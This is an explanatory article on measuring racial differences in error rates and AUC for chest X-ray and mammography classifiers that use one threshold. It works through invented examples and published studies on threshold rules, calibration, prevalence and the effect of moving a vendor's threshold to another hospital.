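# Measuring racial differences in the error rates and AUC of medical imaging classifiers that use one threshold

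## What a subgroup audit of an imaging classifier measures

A medical imaging classifier is a computer model that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a number for how likely the image is to show a particular finding. Hospitals can use these models to prioritize urgent images for radiologists, support diagnosis, or screen large numbers of people. A subgroup audit measures the model's errors separately in several patient groups and compares them. Developers have mostly reported one performance figure for the whole population, which can look good even when the model does badly in one group. Much of the published evidence on race concerns chest X-rays, because researchers can access two large US collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and link the images to each patient's recorded race.

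### From image to decision

The documentation of MIMIC, a family of research databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, includes a sample radiologist's report. It describes frontal and side views of a woman with a suspected pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The radiologist found a large new effusion on the left, a small one on the right and some opacities in the right lower lobe. The closing summary, called the impression, mentions only the large left effusion.

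The model that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built for *CheXpert* takes one view at a time, gives a probability for each of 14 observations, and keeps the highest value for each observation across the views. If pleural effusion gets 0.62 on the frontal view and 0.48 on the side view (both numbers are invented), its score is 0.62. A higher score means the finding is more likely, according to the model.

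To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold, and an image counts as positive if its score reaches that threshold. The woman's X-ray is positive at a threshold of 0.50 and moves up the radiologist's list, but at 0.70 it is negative and does not move up. A global threshold is one cut-off for every patient, and developers usually tune it on the population as a whole.

### Counting errors in two groups

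This example uses ten invented X-rays from group A and ten from group B. The finding is pleural effusion, and the global threshold is 0.50. Each cell gives the number of images and their scores.

| Group A | Effusion present | Effusion absent |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.50 or more (positive) | 5 true positives: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 1 false positive: 0.55 |
| Score below 0.50 (negative) | 1 false negative: 0.35 | 3 true negatives: 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |

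| Group B | Effusion present | Effusion absent |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.50 or more (positive) | 2 true positives: 0.75, 0.60 | 0 false positives |
| Score below 0.50 (negative) | 2 false negatives: 0.45, 0.30 | 6 true negatives: 0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |

Prevalence is the share of a group's images or patients that have the finding. Here it is 60% in group A and 40% in group B.

The true positive rate (TPR), called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of images with the finding that the classifier labels positive. It is 5 / (5 + 1) = 83% in group A and 2 / (2 + 2) = 50% in group B.

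The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the finding that the classifier calls positive, or one minus specificity. It is 1 / (1 + 3) = 25% in group A and 0 / (0 + 6) = 0% in group B. A group's TPR and FPR at a given threshold make up its operating point.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It is calculated by pairing every image that has the finding with every image that lacks it and taking the fraction of pairs in the right order, with a tie counting as half. Group A has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The five effusion images at 0.60 or above score higher than all four images without effusion, which gives 20 correctly ordered pairs. The one at 0.35 scores higher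 than two, so the AUC is 22/24 = 0.92. Group B also has 24 pairs. Its three effusion images at 0.45 or above give 18 correctly ordered pairs and the one at 0.30 gives four, so its AUC is also 22/24 = 0.92.

The classifier therefore ranks patients equally well in both groups, yet it misses half the effusions in group B and one in six in group A. The gap in TPR between A and B is 33 percentage points and the gap in FPR is 25 points. (Ten images a group would be far too few for a real audit.)

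Gaps in false negative and false positive rates affect different patients. A false negative delays care for a patient who has the finding, such as fluid in the chest. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in triage, where a patient whom the model wrongly labels healthy gets lower priority for seeing a clinician. A false positive worries a patient without the finding and perhaps leads to an unnecessary CT scan. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider a missed disease potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a wrongly diagnosed patient still sees a clinician who can correct the error. That ranking suits triage but is less obvious where a positive result leads straight to an invasive test.

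Accuracy, the share of all images that the classifier gets right, would not have shown any of this. It is 8 in 10 in both groups, because group A's one false alarm offsets group B's one extra missed effusion. Pooling the groups can hide even larger differences. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a system that is right on all 90 data points from one group and wrong on all 10 from another, which makes it 90% accurate overall. Groups in medical data can be almost this unequal in size. In the CheXpert sample that Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, 7% of scans come from Black patients. A classifier that was 70% accurate for Black patients and 90% accurate for everyone else would still be 88.6% accurate overall.

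### What "positive" means

MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert both have a "no finding" label, which is positive when the radiologist reported no disease. False positives and false negatives therefore swap meanings. If a "no finding" classifier scores the woman with the large effusion above its threshold, it has wrongly classified her as healthy, which is a false positive, whereas a pleural effusion classifier that misses her effusion produces a false negative.

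Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define the underdiagnosis rate as the FPR of the "no finding" label within a group *s*, or P(Ŷ = 1 | *s*, Y = 0), where Y = 0 means that the patient has some disease and Ŷ = 1 means that the model outputs "no finding". The false negatives of this label are healthy people whom the model flags as ill. A statement such as "the FPR is higher in Black patients" thus means more false alarms if the label is pleural effusion and more missed disease if it is "no finding", so every TPR or FPR has to be reported with what counts as positive.

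The "no finding" label is also less clear than its name suggests. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, the version of the Boston data with ready-made labels, software assigns it only if the report has no positive or uncertain mention of any listed disease (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2024). Mentions of pacemakers and tubes don't prevent the label, but some other phrases do. For example, a report that mentions hyperinflation and no acute disease gets no label at all. When Irvin and colleagues checked their labeling software against radiologists' reading of 1,000 reports, "no finding" had the lowest F1 of the 14 labels for detecting mentions, at 0.769 (F1 combines missed and spurious labels, and 1 is perfect).

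### What an audit needs

An auditor has to have five things in hand.

- The model's score for every test image. Yes-or-no outputs are enough for TPR and FPR at one threshold, but not for the AUC.
- A reference label for every image, against which to count the errors.
- Each patient's race, as the hospital or the patient recorded it.
- An identifier for each patient. Glocker and colleagues' CheXpert sample has 127,118 scans from 42,884 people, about three each. The identifier lets the auditor keep one person's scans out of both the training and the test data, and allow for the likeness between them when estimating uncertainty.
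- A threshold that somebody fixed beforehand on other data. An auditor who could move the cut-off after seeing the test results could make a gap grow or shrink at will.

Published work often omits the threshold. Paul Yi, a radiologist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, and colleagues ask researchers and vendors to document it because changing the threshold can change the gap between groups, according to *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias*, the Radiological Society of North America's summary of their article.

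### MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*, identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the Boston hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all the chest X-rays those patients had at the hospital in the same years. The dataset has 377,110 images in 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients, where a study is the set of images that one report covers. CheXpert comes from Stanford Hospital in California, where Irvin and colleagues gathered 224,316 images of 65,240 inpatients and outpatients, taken between October 2002 and July 2017. It originally included age and sex but not race. *CheXpert Plus*, which Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues released in 2024, adds race, ethnicity, insurance type and the reports.

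Glocker and colleagues kept the Asian, Black and white patients in each dataset. Their counts show that the groups differ in size and in how often the labels are positive.

| Dataset and group | Patients | Share of scans | "No finding" prevalence | Pleural effusion prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, white | 33,338 | 78% | 8% | 41% |
| CheXpert, Asian | 6,642 | 15% | 9% | 42% |
| CheXpert, Black | 2,904 | 7% | 10% | 33% |
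| MIMIC-CXR, white | 32,756 | 77% | 29% | 27% |
| MIMIC-CXR, Asian | 1,881 | 4% | 31% | 27% |
| MIMIC-CXR, Black | 8,572 | 19% | 38% | 16% |

In both hospitals, Black patients' scans show pleural effusion less often than white patients' scans do, and more often have no finding. The hospitals differ from each other more than the racial groups do, with "no finding" applying to about a tenth of the Stanford scans and a third of the Boston scans.

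The reference labels in both datasets come from software that processes the radiologists' reports. In MIMIC-CXR it uses the impression, or the findings section if there is no impression. For the woman with the effusion, it would mark pleural effusion as positive and leave lung opacity blank, although the radiologist mentioned opacities a few lines earlier. Each label can be positive, negative, uncertain or blank, and an auditor has to reduce these four values to two. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues counted everything except positive as negative. This choice matters for findings such as consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material. Consolidation is labeled uncertain in 12.8% of CheXpert's training studies and positive in only 6.8%.

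Chambon and colleagues tested the accuracy of labels that software extracts from radiology reports. The CheXpert software reached an average F1 of 0.92 against radiologists who had read the same reports, but 0.35 against radiologists who had looked only at the images. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from 154 studies, but the drop is very large. In an audit on these data, a classifier's error is strictly a disagreement with a label drawn from a report.

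### How hospitals record race

Most public datasets do not include race. RSNA cites a study by Yi and colleagues in which only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray datasets reported race or ethnicity. When race is recorded, patients have usually reported it themselves at registration, though staff sometimes fill it in. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) linked the primary care records of 5.86 million US patients to their Census Bureau responses. The health records lacked race and ethnicity for 19.3% of patients and disagreed with the Census responses for another 8.0%. Disagreement was lowest for white, Black and Asian patients and highest for Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. Putting patients in the wrong group usually makes the groups' measured error rates more similar, so an audit may understate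 a gap.

The categories are broad, and researchers usually merge them into broader ones. MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital's general database of patient records, combines race and ethnicity in one field with 33 entries. A 2026 study of emergency admissions, *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, reduced them to white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other by taking the first word of each entry. *CheXpert Plus* has separate fields for race and ethnicity, so a patient who is Hispanic and white may count as white at Stanford and as Hispanic in Boston. According to MIMIC's documentation, a patient's demographic details may also differ from one hospital stay to the next, so the auditor needs a rule for conflicting entries.

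MIMIC-CXR does not include race, so researchers add it by matching patient identifiers with MIMIC-IV. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that race was available only for patients who had been in intensive care. About 100,000 X-rays had no race attached because the patients had been seen only in the emergency department. These patients were presumably less ill on average, so an audit of the remaining X-rays describes a sicker population than the one the hospital serves. Race now seems to be available for more patients. MIMIC-IV lists it for hospital admissions, and PhysioNet, which distributes the data, counts 546,028 hospitalizations in version 3.0 and 94,458 intensive care stays. MIMIC's edstays table also has a field for self-reported race at each emergency visit. A new audit could probably recover race for many of the X-rays that the 2021 analysis left out.

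### Why compare groups by race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, define race as a social, political and legal construct, formed by how other people see a person and how that person identifies, and not as a measure of biology or ancestry. Race shapes how people live and how institutions treat them, so an audit that instead groups patients by something observable, such as body size or skin tone, can conclude little about whether a model adds to an existing disadvantage. Barocas and colleagues do see the appeal of such grouping, since it avoids assigning people to contested categories.

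A classifier needs a subgroup audit even if race is not one of its inputs. Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays alone and obtained AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, though radiologists generally regard the task as impossible. An image alone may therefore give a disease classifier information about the patient's race, whether or not the classifier uses it.

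A gap between racial groups shows which patients bear more of a model's errors but does not establish the cause. The groups differ in many ways besides race. For instance, Black patients in Glocker and colleagues' CheXpert sample are on average five to eight years younger than the white and Asian patients, and age affects both which diseases people have and how their X-rays look.

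## Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

In the invented example with ten X-rays per group, the AUC was the same in both groups, but the classifier missed more effusions in group B because that group's scores were lower overall. Any of the usual ways of choosing a global threshold can produce this result.

### Rules for choosing a threshold

Developers normally choose the threshold by applying one of a few rules to validation data, which are images they don't use for training or the final test.

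- Highest F1. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The developer calculates it at many candidate thresholds and keeps the best one. In *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, the researchers broke ties by taking the lowest threshold, because it catches more cases. With few patients, the best threshold can vary from one part of the data to another.
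- A target FPR. Glocker and colleagues set the threshold so that the FPR for all patients together was 0.20. In *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of MRI scans of pancreatic cysts, the researchers required a specificity of at least 90%, roughly that of the least specific of three radiologists who read the scans.
- A target sensitivity. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, took the validation images that had the finding and put the threshold at the 20th percentile of their scores, so that 80% of them counted as positive.
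- The best Youden index, which is TPR − FPR, or the best geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, √(TPR × (1 − FPR)). Both give the error rate among sick patients the same importance as the error rate among healthy ones, however few sick patients there are.
- The costs of the two errors. The developer works out how likely disease must be before acting on it does more good than harm.

Some models come with no chosen threshold. A language model that reads medical images and answers yes or no gives the more probable answer, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) reports that this default had a sensitivity of 0.994 but a specificity of only 0.108 for one finding. A threshold of 0.899, chosen on validation data, had a sensitivity of 0.740 and a specificity of 0.819. For another finding, the best threshold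 was 0.072. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every finding, even within one model.

To derive the cost rule, suppose a patient has a probability *r* of disease, a follow-up test has a cost *c* (in money, discomfort and risk), and treating the disease early has a benefit *b*. The test's average benefit is *r* × *b*, so it is worthwhile when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. If the benefit is 50 times the cost, the threshold is 2%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a general version with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. Its threshold is the benefit of a true negative plus the cost of a false positive, divided by the sum of all four benefits and costs.

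The cost rule needs calibrated scores, which match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of patients with a calibrated score of 0.3 have the finding. The other rules work with any score that ranks patients sensibly.

### The largest group dominates the tuning

The pooled FPR is the number of false positives in the whole population divided by the number of images without the finding. Each group contributes false positives in proportion to its own FPR and its own number of such images, so

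pooled FPR = w_A × FPR_A + w_B × FPR_B + …

where w_A is group A's share of all images without the finding, w_B is group B's share, and the shares add up to 1. (For a "no finding" label, the images that count here are those of sick patients.) The same formula holds for the TPR, with each group's share of the images that do have the finding.

Glocker and colleagues' figures for pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR illustrate the formula. White patients account for 75% of the test scans without effusion, Black patients for 22% and Asian patients for 4%. Their FPRs at the global threshold are 0.22, 0.15 and 0.20. The weighted average is 0.204, which matches the target of 0.20 apart from rounding. The threshold meets its target for the whole population even though the FPR for Black patients is five percentage points below it.

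A small group's error rate can be much further from the pooled rate than a large group's, because a small group has little effect on the pooled rate. In the CheXpert test set, Black patients account for 7% of the scans used to calculate the FPR of "no finding". If their FPR rose from 0.20 to 0.30, the pooled FPR would rise by only 0.7 percentage points.

The rule for choosing the threshold also changes how much influence each group has on it. Effusion is less common in Black patients' scans in MIMIC-CXR, so Black patients have 22% of the scans without effusion but only 13% of those with it. They would therefore have less influence on a threshold chosen to give a sensitivity of 0.80 than on one chosen to give an FPR of 0.20.

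### Two operating points on one curve

Suppose that the scores in each group follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, images without the finding have an average score of 0, and images with it have an average score of 1.5. Group B's scores are all 0.3 lower, so its averages are −0.3 and 1.2. Of the patients without the finding, 80% are in group A.

For a pooled FPR of 0.20, the threshold *t* has to satisfy

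0.8 × P(Z > *t*) + 0.2 × P(Z > *t* + 0.3) = 0.20

where Z is a standard normal variable. The solution is close to 0.79.

| | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 76% | 22% | 0.856 |
| Group B | 66% | 14% | 0.856 |

The AUCs are equal because subtracting 0.3 from every score in group B leaves their order unchanged. The error rates differ because the threshold does not shift with the scores. The classifier misses 24 of every 100 patients with the finding in group A and 34 of every 100 in group B. It gives fewer false alarms in group B, 14 per 100 patients without the finding, compared with 22 in group A.

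The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, and the AUC is the area under it. Both groups have the same curve here, but one threshold puts them at different points on it. Group B would have the same error rates as group A if its threshold were 0.3 lower. An auditor who looked only at the FPR would conclude that the model works better for group B, while looking only at the TPR would lead to the conclusion that it works better for group A.

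Real classifiers show much the same pattern. In MIMIC-CXR, the effusion model that Glocker and colleagues trained had a sensitivity of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.22 for white patients, against 0.79 and 0.15 for Black patients. The Youden index was almost identical, at 0.63 and 0.64. In 60 of the 117 chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues examined, the racial group with the lowest FPR in MIMIC-CXR also had the lowest sensitivity, when chance alone would give about 29. The evidence is firmer for the FPR than for sensitivity, because no racial gap in sensitivity within a single hospital was statistically significant. Far fewer images have a finding than not, so sensitivity is harder to measure precisely.

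### How the gap changes when the threshold moves

The next table applies other rules to the same two groups, assuming that group A also has 80% of the patients with the finding and, for rules that depend on prevalence, that 10% of patients in each group have it. The last rule is for follow-up whose benefit is four times its burden, so the threshold is the score at which 25% of patients have the finding. The error rates come from unrounded thresholds.

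| Rule | Threshold | TPR, A and B | TPR gap (points) | FPR, A and B | FPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled sensitivity of 0.80 | 0.59 | 82%, 73% | 9.0 | 28%, 19% | 9.1 |
| Best Youden index | 0.69 | 79%, 69% | 9.6 | 24%, 16% | 8.4 |
| Pooled FPR of 0.20 | 0.79 | 76%, 66% | 10.2 | 22%, 14% | 7.7 |
| Highest F1 | 1.39 | 55%, 43% | 11.9 | 8%, 5% | 3.7 |
| Costs (threshold at 25% risk) | 1.43 | 53%, 41% | 11.9 | 8%, 4% | 3.4 |

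The geometric mean gives the same threshold as the Youden index here. Every row uses the same model and patients, but the first row has an FPR gap almost three times as large as the last row's and a smaller TPR gap. Two audits of the same classifier could therefore report quite different gaps if they used different rules to choose the threshold.

A shift of 0.3 changes the result only for patients whose scores are within 0.3 of the threshold, so the gap depends on how many patients score in that range. The TPR gap is largest at a threshold of 1.35, halfway between the two groups' centers for images with the finding. The FPR gap is largest at −0.15, halfway between the centers for images without it. At extreme thresholds both gaps shrink toward zero because the classifier labels nearly everyone positive or nearly everyone negative. A small gap at a very high threshold may only mean that the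 classifier misses almost every patient with the finding.

The thresholds chosen by the F1 and cost rules depend on prevalence, even when the score distributions of sick and healthy patients stay the same. If 40% of patients had the finding instead of 10%, the threshold with the highest F1 would fall from 1.39 to about 0.59, and the cost threshold would fall from 1.43 to about 0.22.

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of setting thresholds for rare findings on chest X-rays, using the same model scores. The first chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each finding. The second chose thresholds that caught as many cases as possible in the worst-served group, provided that at least 5% of positive results were correct. Either way, all patients had the same threshold for a given finding. In MIMIC-CXR, switching from the first method to the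 second lowered the share of rare findings missed in the worst-served racial group from 94.5% to 88.0%. It also raised the number of positive calls for rare findings from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies, so radiologists would have had about three times as many alerts to check. The miss rate was still very high, which suggests that the model ranked these findings poorly and that no threshold could have done much better.

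### Equal risk and unequal error rates

In the normal example, one group's scores are too low by a constant amount, but error rates can differ between groups even when scores are perfectly calibrated. In a second example with perfectly calibrated scores, each group has 1,000 patients, and the classifier labels patients positive if their risk is at least 0.25.

| Risk score | Group A: patients | Group A: with disease | Group B: patients | Group B: with disease |
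|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 800 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 150 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 1,000 | 155 |

In group A, 210 of the 260 patients with disease have a risk above the threshold, so the TPR is 81%. Of the 740 patients without disease, 290 are above it, so the FPR is 39%. In group B, 75 of the 155 patients with disease and 125 of the 845 without it are above the threshold, so the TPR is 48% and the FPR is 15%. The AUC is 0.75 in group A and 0.68 in group B.

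In this example, a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of disease in both groups and leads to the same decision, so no patient gets worse treatment because of their group. The error rates differ because group A has more patients at high risk. Among patients with disease, a larger share of those in group B had low risk scores, and a rule based on risk will miss them.

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. How a decision maker treats people at the margin, meaning those right at the threshold, reveals their standard. Error rates average over everyone on either side of the threshold, however far away. Both groups face the same cut-off of 0.25, but the average risk among patients above it is 0.42 in group A and 0.375 in group B.

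The problem first came up in research on discrimination by people. A common test for bias in lending compares how often different groups repay their loans. If a bank holds minority applicants to a higher standard, it will lend only to the safest of them, and they should repay more often. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) points out that repayment rates can also differ without discrimination if the groups have different distributions of risk. The paper develops a test that estimates the threshold and the risk distributions together, applies it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, and finds that simple comparisons of success rates can mislead in practice.

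In the journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of diabetes for about 15,000 US adults from age, body mass index and race, and applied a recommended screening threshold of 1.5%. Diabetes was more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). Among people without diabetes, 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans were above the threshold, a 12-point gap in FPR. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that, for almost every combination of group risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient has unequal FPRs.

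If the hospital in the example above raised group A's threshold to just above 0.3, group A's TPR would fall to 46% and its FPR to 11%, close to group B's rates. But 300 patients in group A with a 30% risk, 90 of whom have the disease, would then no longer get follow-up, while patients in group B with the same risk still would.

Making a model worse can equalize its FPRs across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined predictions of violent reoffending for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but the FPR was much higher for Black defendants. The researchers then merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them their average risk as a score. The FPRs became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, little better than guessing.

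This argument does not justify unequal error rates in every classifier, because it assumes that the risk estimates and labels are accurate and that an error is equally harmful to every patient. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that each assumption can fail. The labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, for example, come from software that reads radiology reports, so some may be wrong.

Calibration alone is also not enough, because a calibrated model can be less informative for one group. Suppose the model cannot distinguish group A's patients at risk 0.1 from those at risk 0.3, perhaps because it was trained on too few images like theirs. It gives all 800 of them a score of 0.175. The scores are still calibrated, since 140 of the 800 have the disease, but only the 200 patients at 0.6 are now above the threshold. The TPR in group A falls to 46% and the FPR to 11%. These rates are almost the same as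 group B's, but group B's are low because its patients are at lower risk, whereas group A's fell because the model is less informative for them. The TPR and FPR alone don't show an auditor which cause applies.

According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), equal performance across groups, including equal error rates, is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data represent the population well but reflect real disparities in it. If the data are unrepresentative because of how patients entered the dataset, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about that selection.

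### What prevalence and severity change

By definition, the TPR includes only patients who have the finding and the FPR includes only patients who don't, so neither rate depends on prevalence. If a hospital starts to see twice as many effusions and the new ones look like the old ones, both rates stay the same.

Prevalence can still affect error rates through the scores. A model that estimates the probability of disease combines the evidence in the image with how common the disease was among similar patients in the training data. The odds of disease (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) after seeing the image are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If an image shows which group a patient probably belongs to, the model can learn different starting odds for each group.

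In MIMIC-CXR, effusion is present in 27% of white patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans, or odds of 0.37 and 0.19. Suppose a model fully uses each group's odds as its starting point. X-ray signs that give a white patient a score of 0.25 would then give a Black patient a score of 0.15, so a threshold of 0.20 would label only the white patient positive. The model could be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it would have a lower TPR and a lower FPR for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues' effusion model also has lower rates for Black patients, though there could be other explanations.

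Corbett-Davies and Goel simulated calibrated risk scores for groups with different prevalence. With the threshold and AUC fixed, the FPR rose with prevalence and was particularly sensitive to it. For calibrated scores, the Youden index is highest when the threshold equals the prevalence. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) reports that the best Youden thresholds for predicting deaths roughly followed the death rate in each diagnostic group. If the aim is the best index in each group, a pooled Youden threshold is therefore likely to be too high for a group with low prevalence and too low for one with high prevalence.

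These differences can be larger at some ages. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) report in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that in CheXpert, the "no finding" label applies to 7% of white and 9% of Black women over 40, compared with 15% of white and 21% of Black women under 40. They argue that such differences shift the TPR and the FPR together and that a single threshold should be expected to perform unequally.

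Severity works differently because it changes only the scores of sick patients. In the normal example, suppose group B's healthy patients have the same scores as group A's, but its sick patients have milder disease, so their scores are centered at 1.2 instead of 1.5. At the threshold of 0.79, both groups have an FPR of 22%, but the TPR is 76% in group A and 66% in group B. Group B's AUC falls to 0.80 because mild disease is harder to tell from health. A gap in TPR without a gap in FPR is a reason to check whether one group's disease is milder or harder to see.

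The choice of which cases to count can affect error rates more than any gap between groups. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five UK screening services. Its sensitivity was 0.913 when they counted only the cancers found at the original screening, but 0.541 when they counted every cancer diagnosed over 39 months, including those that appeared between screenings or at the next one. The specificity was 0.94 either way. If one group had more cancers between screenings than another, perhaps because its members attended less often, a model could have a lower sensitivity for that group without treating any given image differently.

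### Taking a vendor's threshold to another hospital

A hospital that buys a classifier usually gets a recommended threshold with it, but other thresholds are possible. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compares a developer's recommended threshold of 10 with a threshold of 4.5, at which the software's specificity matched that of human readers. Sensitivity was 88.7% at 10 and 92.1% at 4.5.

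The vendor also chose its threshold using different patients and equipment from the hospital's. In the normal example, the global threshold of 0.79 gives a pooled FPR of 15% instead of 20% at a second hospital where group B makes up 80% of the patients without the finding, although neither group's own error rates have changed. If a third hospital's scanners add 0.3 to every score, group A's FPR rises from 22% to 31% and group B's from 14% to 22%. The FPR gap widens from 7.7 to 9.7 points, and the TPR gap narrows from 10.2 to 8.2. The vendor's figures for both gaps would then be wrong for this hospital, even if the vendor had measured them accurately.

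In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found a much larger shift in a Swiss screening program. They ran a commercial classifier, which scores mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from three makes of machine. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. They used the Youden index to choose the general threshold of 23.

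| Machine | Sensitivity at 23 | Specificity at 23 | Best threshold for the machine | Sensitivity there | Specificity there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% | 76.9% | 37 | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| GE | 90.5% | 77.6% | 30 | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Philips | 65.7% | 95.4% | 16 | 77.1% | 92.0% |

Philips machines took a quarter of the images, and the general threshold worked worst on them. However, only 35 of the women examined on Philips machines had cancer, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used to test them, which probably makes the results look better than they should. A separate threshold did not fully solve the problem, because sensitivity on the Philips machines was still the lowest of the three. The study did not compare racial groups, but if patients of different races tend to go to clinics with different machines, differences in error rates between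 machines will show up as differences between races.

Equipment and patients can also change within a vendor's own program. Kelly and colleagues set their system's threshold on data from 2016 and installed it at 12 London screening sites in 2023. In the first weeks, it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team raised the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC per breast was 0.98 both before and after the move, so monitoring only the AUC would not have revealed the problem.

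A threshold can meet its target for one error rate at a new hospital and still do poorly on the other. *Cyst-X* chose thresholds for a specificity of at least 90%, and at an outside center one of its models reached 92.4%. Its sensitivity there was 12.5%, so it missed seven in eight high-risk cases. Its accuracy was still 85.6% because few patients were at high risk. A hospital that wants to know how a vendor's threshold performs on its own patients has to measure both error rates locally, in each group, with enough sick patients to make the sensitivity estimate meaningful.

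## What each group's AUC shows and what it hides

A gap in TPR or FPR may come from the threshold or from the model's ranking of patients, but the AUC reflects only the ranking. *Model-based metrics* (2021) explains that a group's AUC depends only on the score distributions of its patients with the finding and of those without it. Two groups with the same two distributions have the same AUC, even if the finding is far more common in one.

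### Pairs within a group

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so group B's lower scores in the normal-score example left its AUC unchanged. Halving every score wouldn't change it either. An AUC of 0.856 means that if we repeatedly pair a random image with the finding and a random image without it, the one with the finding scores higher in about 86 of 100 pairs. It doesn't mean that the classifier is right about 86% of patients.

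AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, so a single patient doesn't have one. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) contrasts AUC with measures such as a prediction's loss, which an auditor can calculate for each patient and then average. This difference matters when an auditor combines groups.

### Ranking gaps and operating-point gaps

A ranking gap is a difference in AUC between groups. An operating-point gap is a difference in TPR or FPR at the threshold that the groups share. Lotfinia and colleagues argue that closing a ranking gap requires a better model, while a hospital can change an operating-point gap by adjusting the threshold, without retraining the model.

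In the normal-score example, a lower threshold for group B would close the whole gap, but it would not in the variant where group B has milder disease and an AUC of 0.80. In that variant, matching group A's TPR of 76% requires lowering group B's threshold from 0.79 to 0.49, which gives group B an FPR of 31%, against 22% for group A. Lowering the threshold reduces missed disease but increases false alarms, and no threshold gives group B both of group A's rates.

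In *meval*, a toolbox for comparing subgroups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) show an operating-point gap in a chest X-ray model. For the "no finding" label in MIMIC-CXR, specificity differed significantly between racial groups but AUC did not, and Black and white patients had similar ROC curves. The test set had only 1,757 images across five racial groups, so a modest difference in AUC could easily have gone undetected.

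### Pairs that mix two groups

Developers often report one AUC for the whole population. That AUC also includes pairs in which an image with the finding comes from one group and an image without it comes from another. The ten invented X-rays per group from the first example make 100 pairs in all.

| Image with effusion | Image without effusion | Pairs | In the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
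| Group A | Group A | 24 | 22 | 0.92 |
| Group B | Group B | 24 | 22 | 0.92 |
| Group A | Group B | 36 | 34.5 | 0.96 |
| Group B | Group A | 16 | 13 | 0.81 |
| All | All | 100 | 91.5 | 0.915 |

(The half comes from a tie at 0.35.) In general,

pooled AUC = Σ p_g × n_h × AUC(g, h)

where the sum runs over every combination of groups *g* and *h*, p_g is group *g*'s share of all images with the finding, n_h is group *h*'s share of all images without it, and AUC(g, h) is the probability that a random image with the finding from group *g* scores higher than a random image without it from group *h*. When *g* and *h* are the same group, this is the group's own AUC.

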